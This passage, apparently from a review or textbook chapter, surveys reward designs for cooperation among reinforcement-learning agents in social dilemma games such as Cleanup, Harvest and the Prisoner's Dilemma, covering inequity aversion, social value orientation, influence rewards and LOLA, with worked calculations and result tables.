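In experiments run eight years after the first ones, with a different learning algorithm, the original penalty clearly helped groups of three and five agents. In groups of seven, its results varied so much between runs that its small advantage over selfish agents is only weak evidence of a benefit. In groups of five, the lowest-earning agent averaged 252 under the new method and 96 under the original penalty. Agents that valued the others' true rewards collected more in total, 1,530, but left one agent with nothing.

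Not knowing the others' rewards hardly helped in itself. Including expected future reward in step 3 roughly doubled the total reward, because a cleaner no longer looked far behind just before its apples grew. Under the original penalty, a strong aversion to being ahead made agents stop eating altogether, so the researchers had to use a weak one.

Adding the expected future reward failed when agents could see only a 15-by-15 window, the size used in the 2018 experiments. Groups of five earned nothing in Cleanup with this addition and 111 without it. Their estimates of others' rewards were almost perfect, but they misjudged how valuable the others' positions were and reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

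Mohamed and colleagues also used the game Escape Room, in which at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, to open a door. Any agent at the door then gets 10 points. Selfish agents never learned to open it. Inequity-averse agents using estimates reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time.

The researchers then added a record of earnings across episodes, which reduced an agent's reward for escaping if it had been ahead in earlier episodes. All five agents now gained, but their total fell to about 13. They shared the lever-pulling without learning to take turns. Each agent pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, independently of the others, so exactly three pulled it only 18% of the time.

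Inequity aversion had its worst result in Harvest. The groups of seven that fired at one another or almost stopped harvesting had trained with the original penalty and true rewards. They averaged a total of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish agents. At 51 points per hit, they must have averaged at least 38 hits per episode, though runs varied enormously. In 2018, a single agent averse to being behind had been enough to protect the apples. The new experiment used a different learning algorithm, a larger group and the penalty for every agent, so it is unclear which change turned policing into widespread fighting.

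The Harvest agents that doubled the selfish total to 416 without access to others' rewards used estimates of how well the others were doing, but had no penalty for inequality. Their lowest earner averaged 9, compared with 28 among selfish agents. Some of the gain may have come from something other than concern for others. When the researchers only rescaled each agent's own reward, the total rose to 302 and the lowest earner got 31.

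## Rewards that set a preferred split between self and others

Designers can give each agent a preferred split of reward between itself and the others instead of penalising inequality. The split may be equal, selfish or generous. Psychologists call such a preference a person's social value orientation (SVO). They measure it by asking people to choose between ways of dividing money, such as 10 for themselves and 1 for a stranger, or 8 each. The stranger makes no choice, so fear of being exploited can't explain why someone chooses 10 and 1.

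### From given payoffs to effective ones

The psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut argued in 1978 that people adjust the payoffs set by a game's rules to reflect how much they care about each other's results, then act on the adjusted numbers, called effective payoffs. McKee and colleagues adopted this theory for their agents.

The table applies this to the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier. The altruistic player counts only the other player's payoff, and the competitive player counts its own payoff minus the other's.

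| Player's choice | Other's choice | Given payoffs (player, other) | Effective payoff if altruistic | Effective payoff if competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The selfish player should do whatever the other player does. The altruistic player should always cooperate, because this gives a higher effective payoff against both a cooperator (4 instead of 0) and a defector (3 instead of 1). The competitive player should always defect, which earns an effective payoff of 3 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −3 against a defector.

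Against a cooperator, the competitive player accepts 3 points instead of 4 to finish ahead, which a selfish player would never do. This player values beating the other as an end, whereas in a default competitive drive it is a means to other goals.

### The reward angle

Psychologists often express the orientation as an angle on a graph, with a person's own reward on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. An angle of 0° means caring only about oneself, 45° means caring about both equally, and 90° means caring only about the other. Competitive orientations have negative angles.

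McKee and colleagues gave each agent a target angle and penalised it for any difference between the target and the actual split:

$$\theta=\arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),\qquad U_i=r_i-w\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}}-\theta\right|$$

Here rᵢ is agent i's reward, r̄₋ᵢ is the average reward of the others, θ is the actual angle and θ^SVO is the target. The weight w sets the size of the penalty. The angle is based on smoothed rewards, as in Hughes and colleagues' inequity penalty.

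Suppose an agent's smoothed reward is 4 and the others average 1. The angle is arctan(1/4), which is about 14°, or 0.245 radians. With a target of 45° (0.785 radians) and a weight of 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.540, or about 0.11 points at that step. The paper doesn't state the angle's unit, but radians make more sense because in degrees the penalty would be about 6.2 points per step, far more than the 1 point an agent gets for an apple.

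The angle depends only on the ratio between an agent's own reward and the others' average, so rewards of 40 and 10 bring the same penalty as 4 and 1. An agent with a target of 45° incurs no penalty as long as its reward equals the others' average, however small that is, so this "prosocial" target rewards equality rather than generosity.

An agent with a target of 0° isn't strictly selfish either. It is penalized whenever the others have a positive reward, so it can gain if they get less. Guo and colleagues used the same formula in *SocialJax*, and their results suggest that this penalty matters. In Coins, any coin gives the agent that takes it 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's color also deducts 2 points from that player. Pairs trained only on their own reward collected a total of 39, while pairs with a 0° target collected 12. In Mushrooms, where some mushrooms feed only the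 eater and others feed the group, the totals were 232 and 6. Guo and colleagues did not investigate these differences, but the penalty most likely made the agents mildly competitive.

McKee and colleagues seem to have applied the same weight at every angle, so their "selfish" populations probably had this competitive element too. That element is unlikely to explain why those populations failed, since agents trained only on their own reward also do badly in Harvest and Cleanup.

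### Uniform and mixed populations

For each game, McKee and colleagues trained 12 uniform populations of 30 agents, four at each of three target angles, with five agents playing at a time. They also trained 80 mixed populations, drawing the agents' target angles from a bell curve with an average between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table shows the average total return, with the standard deviation across populations in brackets.

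| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (102) | −10 (12) |
| All 45° | 666 (52) | 1 (2) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (248) | 564 (235) |
| Mixed, average 15° | 553 (575) | 0 (6) |
| Mixed, average 30° | 659 (107) | 2 (2) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (236) | 6 (7) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 (122) | 319 (335) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (233) | 1,939 (561) |

The median scores in the paper are close to one-thirtieth of these totals, so the totals probably cover all 30 agents rather than the five in one game. They shouldn't be compared with the group totals from other experiments.

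High targets worked best in both games, but uniform altruists did best in HarvestPatch and mixed populations averaging 75° did best in Cleanup. The researchers chose the weights, 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup, by testing altruistic populations, so other weights might have suited the lower targets better.

For each game, McKee and colleagues also studied how individual agents behaved in one mixed population whose targets averaged 75°. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, which allowed the patch to recover. They also stayed farther from other agents, so fewer agents harvested the same patch at once. In Cleanup, each extra degree in an agent's target was associated with about 1.7 more units of waste cleaned per episode. Agents with higher targets also tended to leave for the river while apples were still in view.

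### Why moderate concern failed in Cleanup

The formula may explain why a 45° target did so little in Cleanup. Suppose one agent cleans the river while the other four eat the apples that grow as a result. The cleaner has no reward and the others have some, so its angle is 90°. With a weight of 0.1, the cleaner loses about 0.08 points per step under a 45° target, in addition to getting no apples, but would lose no points under a 90° target.

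A 45° agent can avoid the penalty by cleaning some of the time and eating as much as the others, but it has to discover this combination. It isn't rewarded for the extra apples that its cleaning brings the others. Once the rewards are equal, doubling everyone else's harvest would only penalize it for having less than they do.

Guo and colleagues' more recent experiments, which used PPO and uniform groups, show a similar pattern. In Coop Mining, an agent can dig up iron alone or work with others to get gold, which is worth more. In Gift Refinement, a token triples when an agent gives it away, but the agent has to trust others to give something back. The table gives the total return for different target angles.

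| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 |
| Coop Mining | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 |
| Harvest, open map | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 |
| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 |

In Coins, a target of 45° was almost as good as 90°. Taking the other player's coin immediately makes the split unequal, so the penalty follows directly from the harmful action. In Cleanup and Harvest, the effects of harmful actions come later.

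Moderate concern for others worked much better in Cleanup when Guo and colleagues used a different formula, called reward exchange. Each agent keeps part of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In one version with seven agents, an agent gets 0.4 points for eating an apple and 0.1 points for each apple that another agent eats. Cleaning then increases an agent's reward if it brings the others more than four apples for each one the agent gives up.

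Groups trained this way collected 1,260 in Cleanup, although each agent valued another's apple only a quarter as much as its own. The total rose to 1,780 when agents valued another's apple half as much as their own, but it was only 970 when they valued all apples equally, possibly because a fully shared reward makes credit assignment harder. The failure at 45° was therefore due at least partly to a formula that rewards an equal split and ignores the size of the harvest.

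Harvest on the open map required more concern for others. When agents valued another's apple a quarter as much as their own, the total rose only from 67 to 70, but when they valued it half as much, the total rose to 283. On a map that divided the apples between two rooms, valuing another's apple a quarter as much raised the total from 71 to 191. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the walls, which make restraint easier.

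### Why uniform altruists produced unequal outcomes

The altruistic populations had high total returns, but a few agents received most of the reward. These populations scored 0.29 for equality in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup, on a scale from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same). The mixed populations averaging 75° scored 0.76 and 0.87.

When all agents have a target of 90°, each agent's penalty is smallest when the others get all the apples, but some agent has to eat them. The agent with the highest reward always gets at least as much as the average of the others, so its angle can't be above 45° and it must miss the target by at least 45°. In McKee and colleagues' populations, most agents learned to serve the others, and a small number learned to eat what the rest provided.

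Agents kept these roles when their group changed, which causes trouble when researchers draw groups at random. Suppose 24 of the 30 agents always clean and the other six always eat. In about 30% of games, all five players would be cleaners and nobody would eat the apples.

Altruistic agents can also hold back too much. In Guo and colleagues' open Harvest game, agents with a 90° target left an average of 38 apples on the map and collected 255, while agents trained on the group's total reward left 24 and collected 420. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may leave apples for others to pick, which lowers the harvest if the others leave them too. Counting only the remaining apples would make the 90° agents look more cooperative.

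Agents also split into eaters and cleaners without the angle formula. Mohamed and colleagues trained each agent on its reward plus a weighted sum of its own and the others' smoothed rewards. In Cleanup, this raised the average total reward for groups of five from 248 to 1,405, but the two lowest earners did 86% of the cleaning and the lowest earned 5. In Harvest, it raised the total for groups of seven from 211 to 744, and agents ate their apples at step 349 on average instead of step 46. The lowest earner got about 3, compared with 28 in the selfish groups. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports that extreme altruism made both rewards and work much less equal in Cleanup, even with only two agents.

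McKee and colleagues argue that mixing orientations prevents this division into fixed roles. An agent with a target of 75° avoids the penalty when the others' average reward is about 3.7 times its own, so it has some reason to eat as well as clean. Agents with lower targets have more reason to eat, so the group doesn't depend on identical altruists splitting into eaters and cleaners.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. McKee and colleagues didn't train a uniform population at 75°, so the best mixed populations differed from the uniform altruists in both variety and average target. The only direct comparison is at 45°, where mixing raised the total from 666 to 764 in HarvestPatch and from 1 to 6 in Cleanup. Both differences are small compared with the variation between mixed populations. Guo and colleagues found that uniform groups did worse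 in Cleanup at 67.5° than at 90°. This gives the explanation some support, because a lower target alone may not explain the mixed populations' success, though the two studies used different learning algorithms and group sizes.

### Other incentive structures and new partners

HarvestPatch and Cleanup cover only two kinds of conflict. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) tested mixed orientations in games based on the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games, two players walk around collecting cooperative and defecting tokens. When one hits the other with a beam, both receive payoffs based on the tokens they hold. The paper also used Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game with incentives similar to Chicken.

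They replaced the target angle with a weighted sum:

$$\hat r_i=r_i\cos\theta_i+\bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i$$

At 0° the agent gets only its own reward, so it is strictly selfish. At −15° it gets 0.97 times its own reward minus 0.26 times the others' average reward.

Agents with different angles learned clearly different policies in all four games, while agents trained without the added preference behaved much alike. In Externality Mushrooms, agents with high angles ate more of the mushrooms that feed others, while those with low or negative angles ate more of the ones that feed only the eater. Agents with low or negative angles even ate a kind that takes 0.1 points from the eater and destroys some of the mushrooms others could have eaten. Designers can therefore make agents generous or willing to harm others by changing the angle.

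Madhushani and colleagues then froze these policies and used them as training partners for a new, selfish agent. This agent learned a best response, the policy that earns it the most against those partners. The researchers tested it with partners it had not trained with, including some that always cooperate, some that always defect and some that retaliate. The table compares it with a selfish agent trained against selfish partners and with the original selfish agents. In each test, the worst agent scores 0 and the best scores 1, and the table shows each agent's average across the tests.

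| Game | Best response to varied orientations | Best response to selfish partners | Original selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with varied orientations gave the best result only in the Stag Hunt, where the margin was small and based on three training runs. The selfish partners had all learned to defect, so an agent trained with them learned to defect too. With varied partners, the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and usually defect against defectors. In Externality Mushrooms, the training partners' skill mattered more than their orientation. Agents that also trained with earlier, less skilled versions of their partners scored 0.764 when the partners had varied orientations and 0.846 when they were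 selfish.

The payoffs partly explain why variety did not help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this version, a player who cooperates with a cooperator loses 2 points and gives the other 3, so cooperating is worthwhile when 3 sin θ > 2 cos θ, which means θ above about 34°. A player who cooperates with a defector loses 1 point and gives the other 4, so cooperating is worthwhile above about 14°. The training partners had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. In any single encounter, the two with the lower angles therefore did best by defecting and the two with the higher angles by cooperating, whatever the other player did.

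The partners did learn these unconditional policies. Since none of the partners rewarded cooperation or punished defection, the new agent learned to defect every time, even against test partners that retaliate.

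## Rewards for influencing what others do

Unlike inequality penalties and preferred splits, the influence reward does not build concern about other agents' rewards into training. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what their co-players did, whether the change helped or hurt those co-players. Groups with this reward collected more apples than selfish groups in both Cleanup and Harvest, even though the reward sounds more like a drive for control than a reason to share.

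### How the reward works

The reward compares what a co-player is likely to do with what it would have been likely to do if the agent had acted differently. For an agent k and a co-player j, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take j's probabilities for its next action, given what k actually did.
2. Replace k's action with others it could have taken, and find j's probabilities in each case.
3. Average these probabilities, giving more weight to the actions k was more likely to take.
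4. Reward k for the difference between the probabilities in step 1 and the average in step 3.

The usual measure of this difference is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Adding up over all co-players gives

$$c_k=\sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j\mid a_k,s_j)\,\big\|\,p(a_j\mid s_j)\,\big],\qquad D_{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

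Here a is an action and s_j is the situation as j observes it. Agent k trains on αe + βc, where e is its extrinsic reward, c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights.

Suppose k can see the apple field in Cleanup and j can't. k moves towards the field on 20% of steps and stays still on the rest. The probabilities in the table are made up.

| k's action | How often | j goes to the field | j stays away | Influence reward |
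|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Stays still | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

The reward for moving is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.26) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.74), or about 0.92. Moving earns more than staying still because it is rarer and shifts j's behavior further from its average.

The average reward of 0.25 is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much one reveals about the other. Jaques and colleagues proved that the average influence reward always equals this quantity. The reward would be zero if j ignored k. It would also be zero if k always moved, because k's action would never differ from the average. An agent therefore earns nothing by putting constant pressure on others, since it is rewarded only when it varies what it does and they respond.

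### Three experiments in Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in groups of five agents with fining beams. They compared these agents with selfish ones trained by A3C, a standard method, and with agents that had the same extra information or network parts but no influence reward. They searched for good training settings for each kind of agent, then ran the best settings five times, each with a different random seed.

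In the first experiment, only some agents received the influence reward. These influencers acted first at each step, and the others saw their actions before choosing. The program read the other agents' action probabilities directly from their networks. Seeing others' actions helped a little by itself, but groups with the reward eventually collected significantly more in both games. Groups did best with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest. The best Cleanup setting also rewarded the other agents for responding, so the gain there didn't come only from rewarding the influencer.

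The second experiment added messages. At each step, every agent sent a symbol that the others saw at the next step. The influence reward trained only the choice of symbol, while the game's own reward trained the agents' movements. These groups learned faster than groups that chose their symbols for the game's reward alone, and collected more reward for most of training. In Cleanup, the best setting used none of the game's reward to train the messages.

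Agents in the third experiment could not access each other's networks. Each trained a model to predict what the others would do next and used it to estimate its own influence on the agents it could see. These groups consistently collected more than groups that learned to make the same predictions without being rewarded for influence.

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
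| Inequity aversion, from Hughes and colleagues | 275 | 750 |
| Basic influence | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions finished with higher totals than the selfish agents, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The learned model did best in Cleanup and worst of the three in Harvest.

Jaques and colleagues took these totals as evidence of cooperation. They discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Such a group could get a very high total because fewer agents were stripping the patches, as happened with time-outs in Perolat and colleagues' experiment. The influence groups still scored higher when Jaques and colleagues multiplied each total by an equality score, so it is less likely that a few agents took everything.

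### The agent whose movements became a signal

Recordings of a successful Cleanup group showed one way influence could help. While the other agents wandered, waiting for apples to grow, the group's single influencer stood still unless it was going after an apple.

The influencer's movements therefore carried information. A co-player that couldn't see the apple could infer that one was nearby when the influencer moved. If the influencer stayed still, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet, and keep cleaning. Jaques and colleagues compared this to the dance honeybees use to tell each other about food, and saw a similar effect in Harvest.

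An agent rewarded for influencing others can learn to move only when there are apples, because co-players have no reason to respond to random movement. Co-players that follow its movements can then find more food, and the agent earns reward when they respond. It ends up sharing useful information with agents that compete with it for the same apples, although it isn't rewarded for their success.

Agents can share information without showing restraint, however. In Cleanup, sharing can save them wasted trips between the river and the field. In Harvest, agents have to leave some apples so the patch can regrow, and knowing where the apples are could just as easily help them strip it. The signal alone doesn't explain why the Harvest total more than doubled.

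### Why agents heed messages

An agent can ignore a message. In the second experiment, the listeners chose their movements only for extrinsic reward, so they had no reason to keep responding to a symbol unless doing so earned them more. A sender could therefore gain lasting influence only by sending messages that were useful to the listeners.

The results fit this argument. Senders matched their symbols to their own actions more consistently than agents without the influence reward. Listeners responded selectively, and an agent's influence was above its own average on fewer than 10% of steps. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, agents that responded more to messages tended to get more reward themselves, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. These correlations don't prove that the messages caused the higher rewards, since agents in runs where training went well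 might both respond more to messages and get more reward.

Jaques and colleagues point out that their agents met repeatedly, so a sender that lied would lose its influence. Agents that meet only once lack this protection. The argument also has a gap when messages are reliable, because a threat can be worth heeding. If a symbol regularly comes before a fine, a listener does better to leave when it sees the symbol, but it would be even better off without the threat. The experiment gave agents little reason to make such threats, because the influence reward did not train them to carry any out.

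### When the same reward favors blocking

Agents are less protected from influence through actions, because they can't ignore another agent standing in their way. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may influence others in uncooperative ways, and that the result may depend on the game and the weight given to the influence reward.

They also built a small test in which influence was helpful. One agent was shut in a box, and the other could either let it out or eat from an endless supply of apples. Selfish agents never opened the box, but agents with the influence reward opened it in 88% of episodes, usually within the first few steps, and gained a burst of influence when they did. They gave up almost nothing by releasing the other agent, since the apples could not run out. In Harris and Suo's maze, by contrast, the AI agent had the most POWER where it could trap the other agent.

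A slightly different setting would reward obstruction. Suppose a patch of apples has a narrow entrance, and agent k stands beside it. On 20% of steps, k moves into the entrance. Agent j has learned that it can't get past, so it turns back with probability 0.9 when k blocks the way and 0.1 when k stands aside. These are the same probabilities as in the earlier table, so blocking earns the same 0.92 as signaling that there are apples. Blocking also saves the apples for k, so it may bring more extrinsic reward too.

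The fining beam could serve the same purpose if j learned to retreat whenever k took aim. With an influence weight of 0.15, a threat that earns 0.92 adds about 0.14 points to k's reward. A hit lowers k's reward by 1 point, but k would make up for that loss if the hit made j respond to eight more threats.

This case is hypothetical, and the high totals in the experiments suggest that the agents did not fine each other often. But it shows that an agent can earn the reward by intimidating others as well as by guiding them. Whether the reward produces cooperation depends on which of the two is easier to learn and brings in more apples.

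### Influence as a form of empowerment

The influence reward is closely related to empowerment, which is the largest mutual information an agent could achieve between its actions and what it later observes. An agent has high empowerment if it can reliably bring about many different futures, whether or not they are useful. Unlike POWER, empowerment doesn't depend on any reward function. Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment because it encourages an agent to gain control over what others do.

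Other researchers have used empowerment for hostile purposes. Jaques and colleagues describe a 2018 project in which Guckelsberger and colleagues created a video-game opponent that increased its own empowerment, reduced the player's, and sought control over the player's next state. This last goal mostly made the opponent stay close to the player.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) studied agents that seek control over their own futures and treat others' actions as interference. They calculated the agents' actions directly instead of training the agents. Two agents joined by a tendon cooperated when they had similar strength but formed a dominance hierarchy when one was stronger. In a simulated flock, the same motive split 125 agents into two bands heading in opposite directions.

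These agents are very different from the apple collectors in Cleanup and Harvest, but the effect of unequal strength is still relevant. The apple collectors all have the same abilities, so their higher total rewards don't show that a reward for control would be just as harmless if one agent could overpower the rest.

### Later tests and revisions

Later tests have given the influence reward much less support, though none of those described here repeated the original experiments exactly. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020) combined influence with a reward for curiosity in Cleanup and Harvest. Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that either kind of intrinsic reward changed the results with PPO, but did not tune the training settings. The notes in one copy of *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, the public code for the games, also describe results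 from untuned PPO and list A3C, the original method, as untested.

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, found that the influence reward hardly improved the group's total in Coins or Cleanup over five runs. Their version of Cleanup had a small map and no beams, so agents had to walk to the waste to remove it. Signals about distant apples may have been less useful there than on the original map.

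The reward also did poorly in teamwork tasks where the agents had no conflict of interest. Fayad and Ibrahim (2021), in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*, rewarded agents for helping teammates make progress. In a task where two agents had to push a heavy box together, their method scored 147 on average and the original influence reward scored 87. In a task where both agents had to reach the same room, their method succeeded 68% of the time and the original reward 25%. Their method also encouraged agents to try new behavior, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from redefining influence.

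Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, criticize the KL divergence for ignoring how a co-player's behavior changes. They instead measure how much each agent's actions raise or lower the other's expected reward, and keep a running balance of the difference. An agent's intrinsic reward is this balance multiplied by the effect of its latest action on the co-player's expected reward. If the co-player has raised the agent's expected reward by 2 points more than the agent has raised the co-player's, the balance is 2, and raising the co-player's expected reward by another 0.5 points earns the agent 1. If the balance is −2, lowering the co-player's expected reward by 0.5 points earns 1. The reward therefore encourages both help and punishment, but only in response to what the co-player has done.

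In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two selfish learners averaged −1.98 each. When one had the reciprocal reward, both averaged about −1.05. In Coins, a selfish learner paired with a reciprocal agent learned to take fewer of the other's coins, and both ended with positive scores.

Zhou and colleagues also trained an agent to influence how its co-player learned, using only the agent's own extrinsic reward. It exploited the selfish learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, averaging −0.65 while the learner averaged −1.88. In Coins, it collected coins before the learner could reach them. The agent used its influence competitively even though it had no intrinsic reward for harming or controlling others.

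More recent proposals also change which kinds of influence earn a reward. *MAGIC* (2026), a method for teams, adjusts the reward for affecting teammates according to whether the action benefits the team. *Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards agents for both influencing and responding to a partner. Responsiveness alone wouldn't rule out intimidation, since an agent that retreats from every threat is highly responsive. Ruling out intimidation requires information about who benefits. The reciprocal agents get this information by observing everyone's rewards, which the original influence reward was designed to avoid.

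## Selfish reward with varied or uncertain partners

Two selfish agents that train only against each other usually learn to defect in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, although both would earn more by cooperating. Researchers have found ways to get such agents to cooperate without giving them a permanent concern for others. Some methods keep the reward selfish and vary the partners an agent meets. Others change how the agent learns, or alter its reward during training and then test it on purely selfish reward.

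### Why selfish pairs settle on defection

Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point per round, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, the defector gains 2 points and the cooperator loses 1.

In a single round, defecting always scores 1 point more than cooperating. Over many rounds, cooperating can score higher if the partner reciprocates. The best-known reciprocating policy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate indefinitely, and neither gains by changing its policy if it values future rounds enough. Mutual defection is also stable, because an agent whose partner always defects only loses points by cooperating.

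In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin calculated how responsive a partner must be for cooperation to pay. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the agent has cooperated and with probability q after it has defected. The difference, r = p − q, is the partner's degree of reciprocity. If the agent cooperates in a share x of rounds, the partner cooperates in a share q + rx in the long run. With a cost c and a benefit b, the agent's average payoff is

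$$b(q+rx)-cx = bq+(br-c)x$$

Cooperating more therefore raises the agent's payoff only if r is greater than c/b, which is 1/2 in the example. Tit-for-tat has an r of 1, while a partner that always cooperates or always defects has an r of 0. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, r exceeds 1/2 only one time in eight. An untrained agent is likely to have a partner that doesn't make cooperation worthwhile, so it learns to cooperate less, and its partner usually does too.

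Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of selfish agents in this game with every payoff lowered by 2, so mutual cooperation gave each agent −1 and mutual defection gave each −2. The agents averaged −1.98, so almost all of them ended up defecting.

This outcome is common but not inevitable. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning agents can learn to cooperate even if they remember only the last round. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026), two learners may cooperate often, rarely or never, depending on their learning rate and discount factor. Giving more weight to future rewards favors cooperation here, whereas it encouraged attacks in Gathering. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026)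 likewise finds that self-interested agents can learn to cooperate when they value the future more than a short-term temptation.

### Populations that learn at different speeds

Wolfe and Plotkin found that selfish agents could learn to cooperate in a large population if some learned faster than others. In their simulations, each of 2,500 agents played all the others, then adjusted its chances of cooperating after a partner cooperated and after a partner defected, in whatever direction would most increase its average payoff. When all agents learned at the same speed, they all ended up defecting. When their speeds varied widely around the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, a policy of always returning cooperation and sometimes forgiving defection. When the benefit of cooperation was twice its cost, agents forgave defection about half the time.

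Both populations first became less forgiving. Fast learners soon stopped cooperating altogether, but some slow learners were still returning cooperation when forgiveness had almost disappeared. Agents that return cooperation do especially well against each other. Enough of them were left to make reciprocity rewarding, and the rest of the population moved towards it.

When Wolfe and Plotkin randomly disturbed the final policies, populations with varied speeds recovered cooperation in all 500 simulations, while populations with a single speed never did. In a large population, small random errors in learning had a similar effect to varied speeds, but an isolated pair with the same errors still learned to defect.

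Another option is to let agents choose their partners. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which this choice was enough for selfish learners to start cooperating. Partner choice works when it makes cooperative agents meet more often or stay together longer, so defectors have fewer chances to exploit them.

### Anticipating how a partner will learn

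Foerster and colleagues kept the selfish reward and changed the learning rule. An ordinary learner looks for the change in its own policy that would earn more against its partner's current policy. Their method, called LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), also takes into account how the partner will learn in response. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that define the two agents' policies, agent 1 tries to maximize

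$$V_1(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$$

where V₁ is agent 1's expected long-run reward and Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step. That step depends on agent 1's policy. If agent 1 returns cooperation and punishes defection, the partner's next step will be towards cooperating, which benefits agent 1. Reciprocity is therefore worth learning as a way to influence the partner, even before it earns any more in the current game.

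The table shows the average reward per round for each combination of learners.

| Agent's learning rule | Ordinary partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever rule its partner uses. When a LOLA agent meets an ordinary learner, both get more than two ordinary learners would, but the LOLA agent gets more than its partner. In the main experiment, Foerster and colleagues classed 81% of LOLA policies as tit-for-tat, compared with 20.8% of ordinary ones. A fifth of the ordinary pairs can't have cooperated, though, because their average reward would then have been about −1.8 instead of −1.98.

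LOLA also worked in Coins, where a player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but the other player loses 2 points if the coin was their color. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own color, while ordinary learners took both colors indiscriminately. At 80%, each coin adds an average of 0.6 points to the pair's total, compared with zero when half the coins taken are the player's own color.

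However, these agents had direct access to each other's policy parameters. When they had to estimate those parameters from behavior, the share of own-color coins fell to about 60%, which adds only 0.2 points per coin. LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this is false when both agents use LOLA.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) gave some agents a memory that spans many games, so these agents could observe and influence their partners' learning without access to their partners' policies. The partners still had to be a different kind of learner that updated its policy more often.

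### From extortion to cooperation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, removed this distinction. All of their learning agents had the same selfish reward throughout training. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy defined by five random probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Games lasted 100 rounds, with the payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0 from the earlier example. Agents were not told which kind of partner they had.

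The agents learned to cooperate with each other, but probably not directly from playing against the random strategies. If those strategies responded only to the agent's own last move, cooperating would be the better choice against just one in eight, as before. Partway through training, the agents defected heavily against fixed strategies that didn't resemble tit-for-tat.

To find out how cooperation arose, Weis and colleagues reproduced it in stages:

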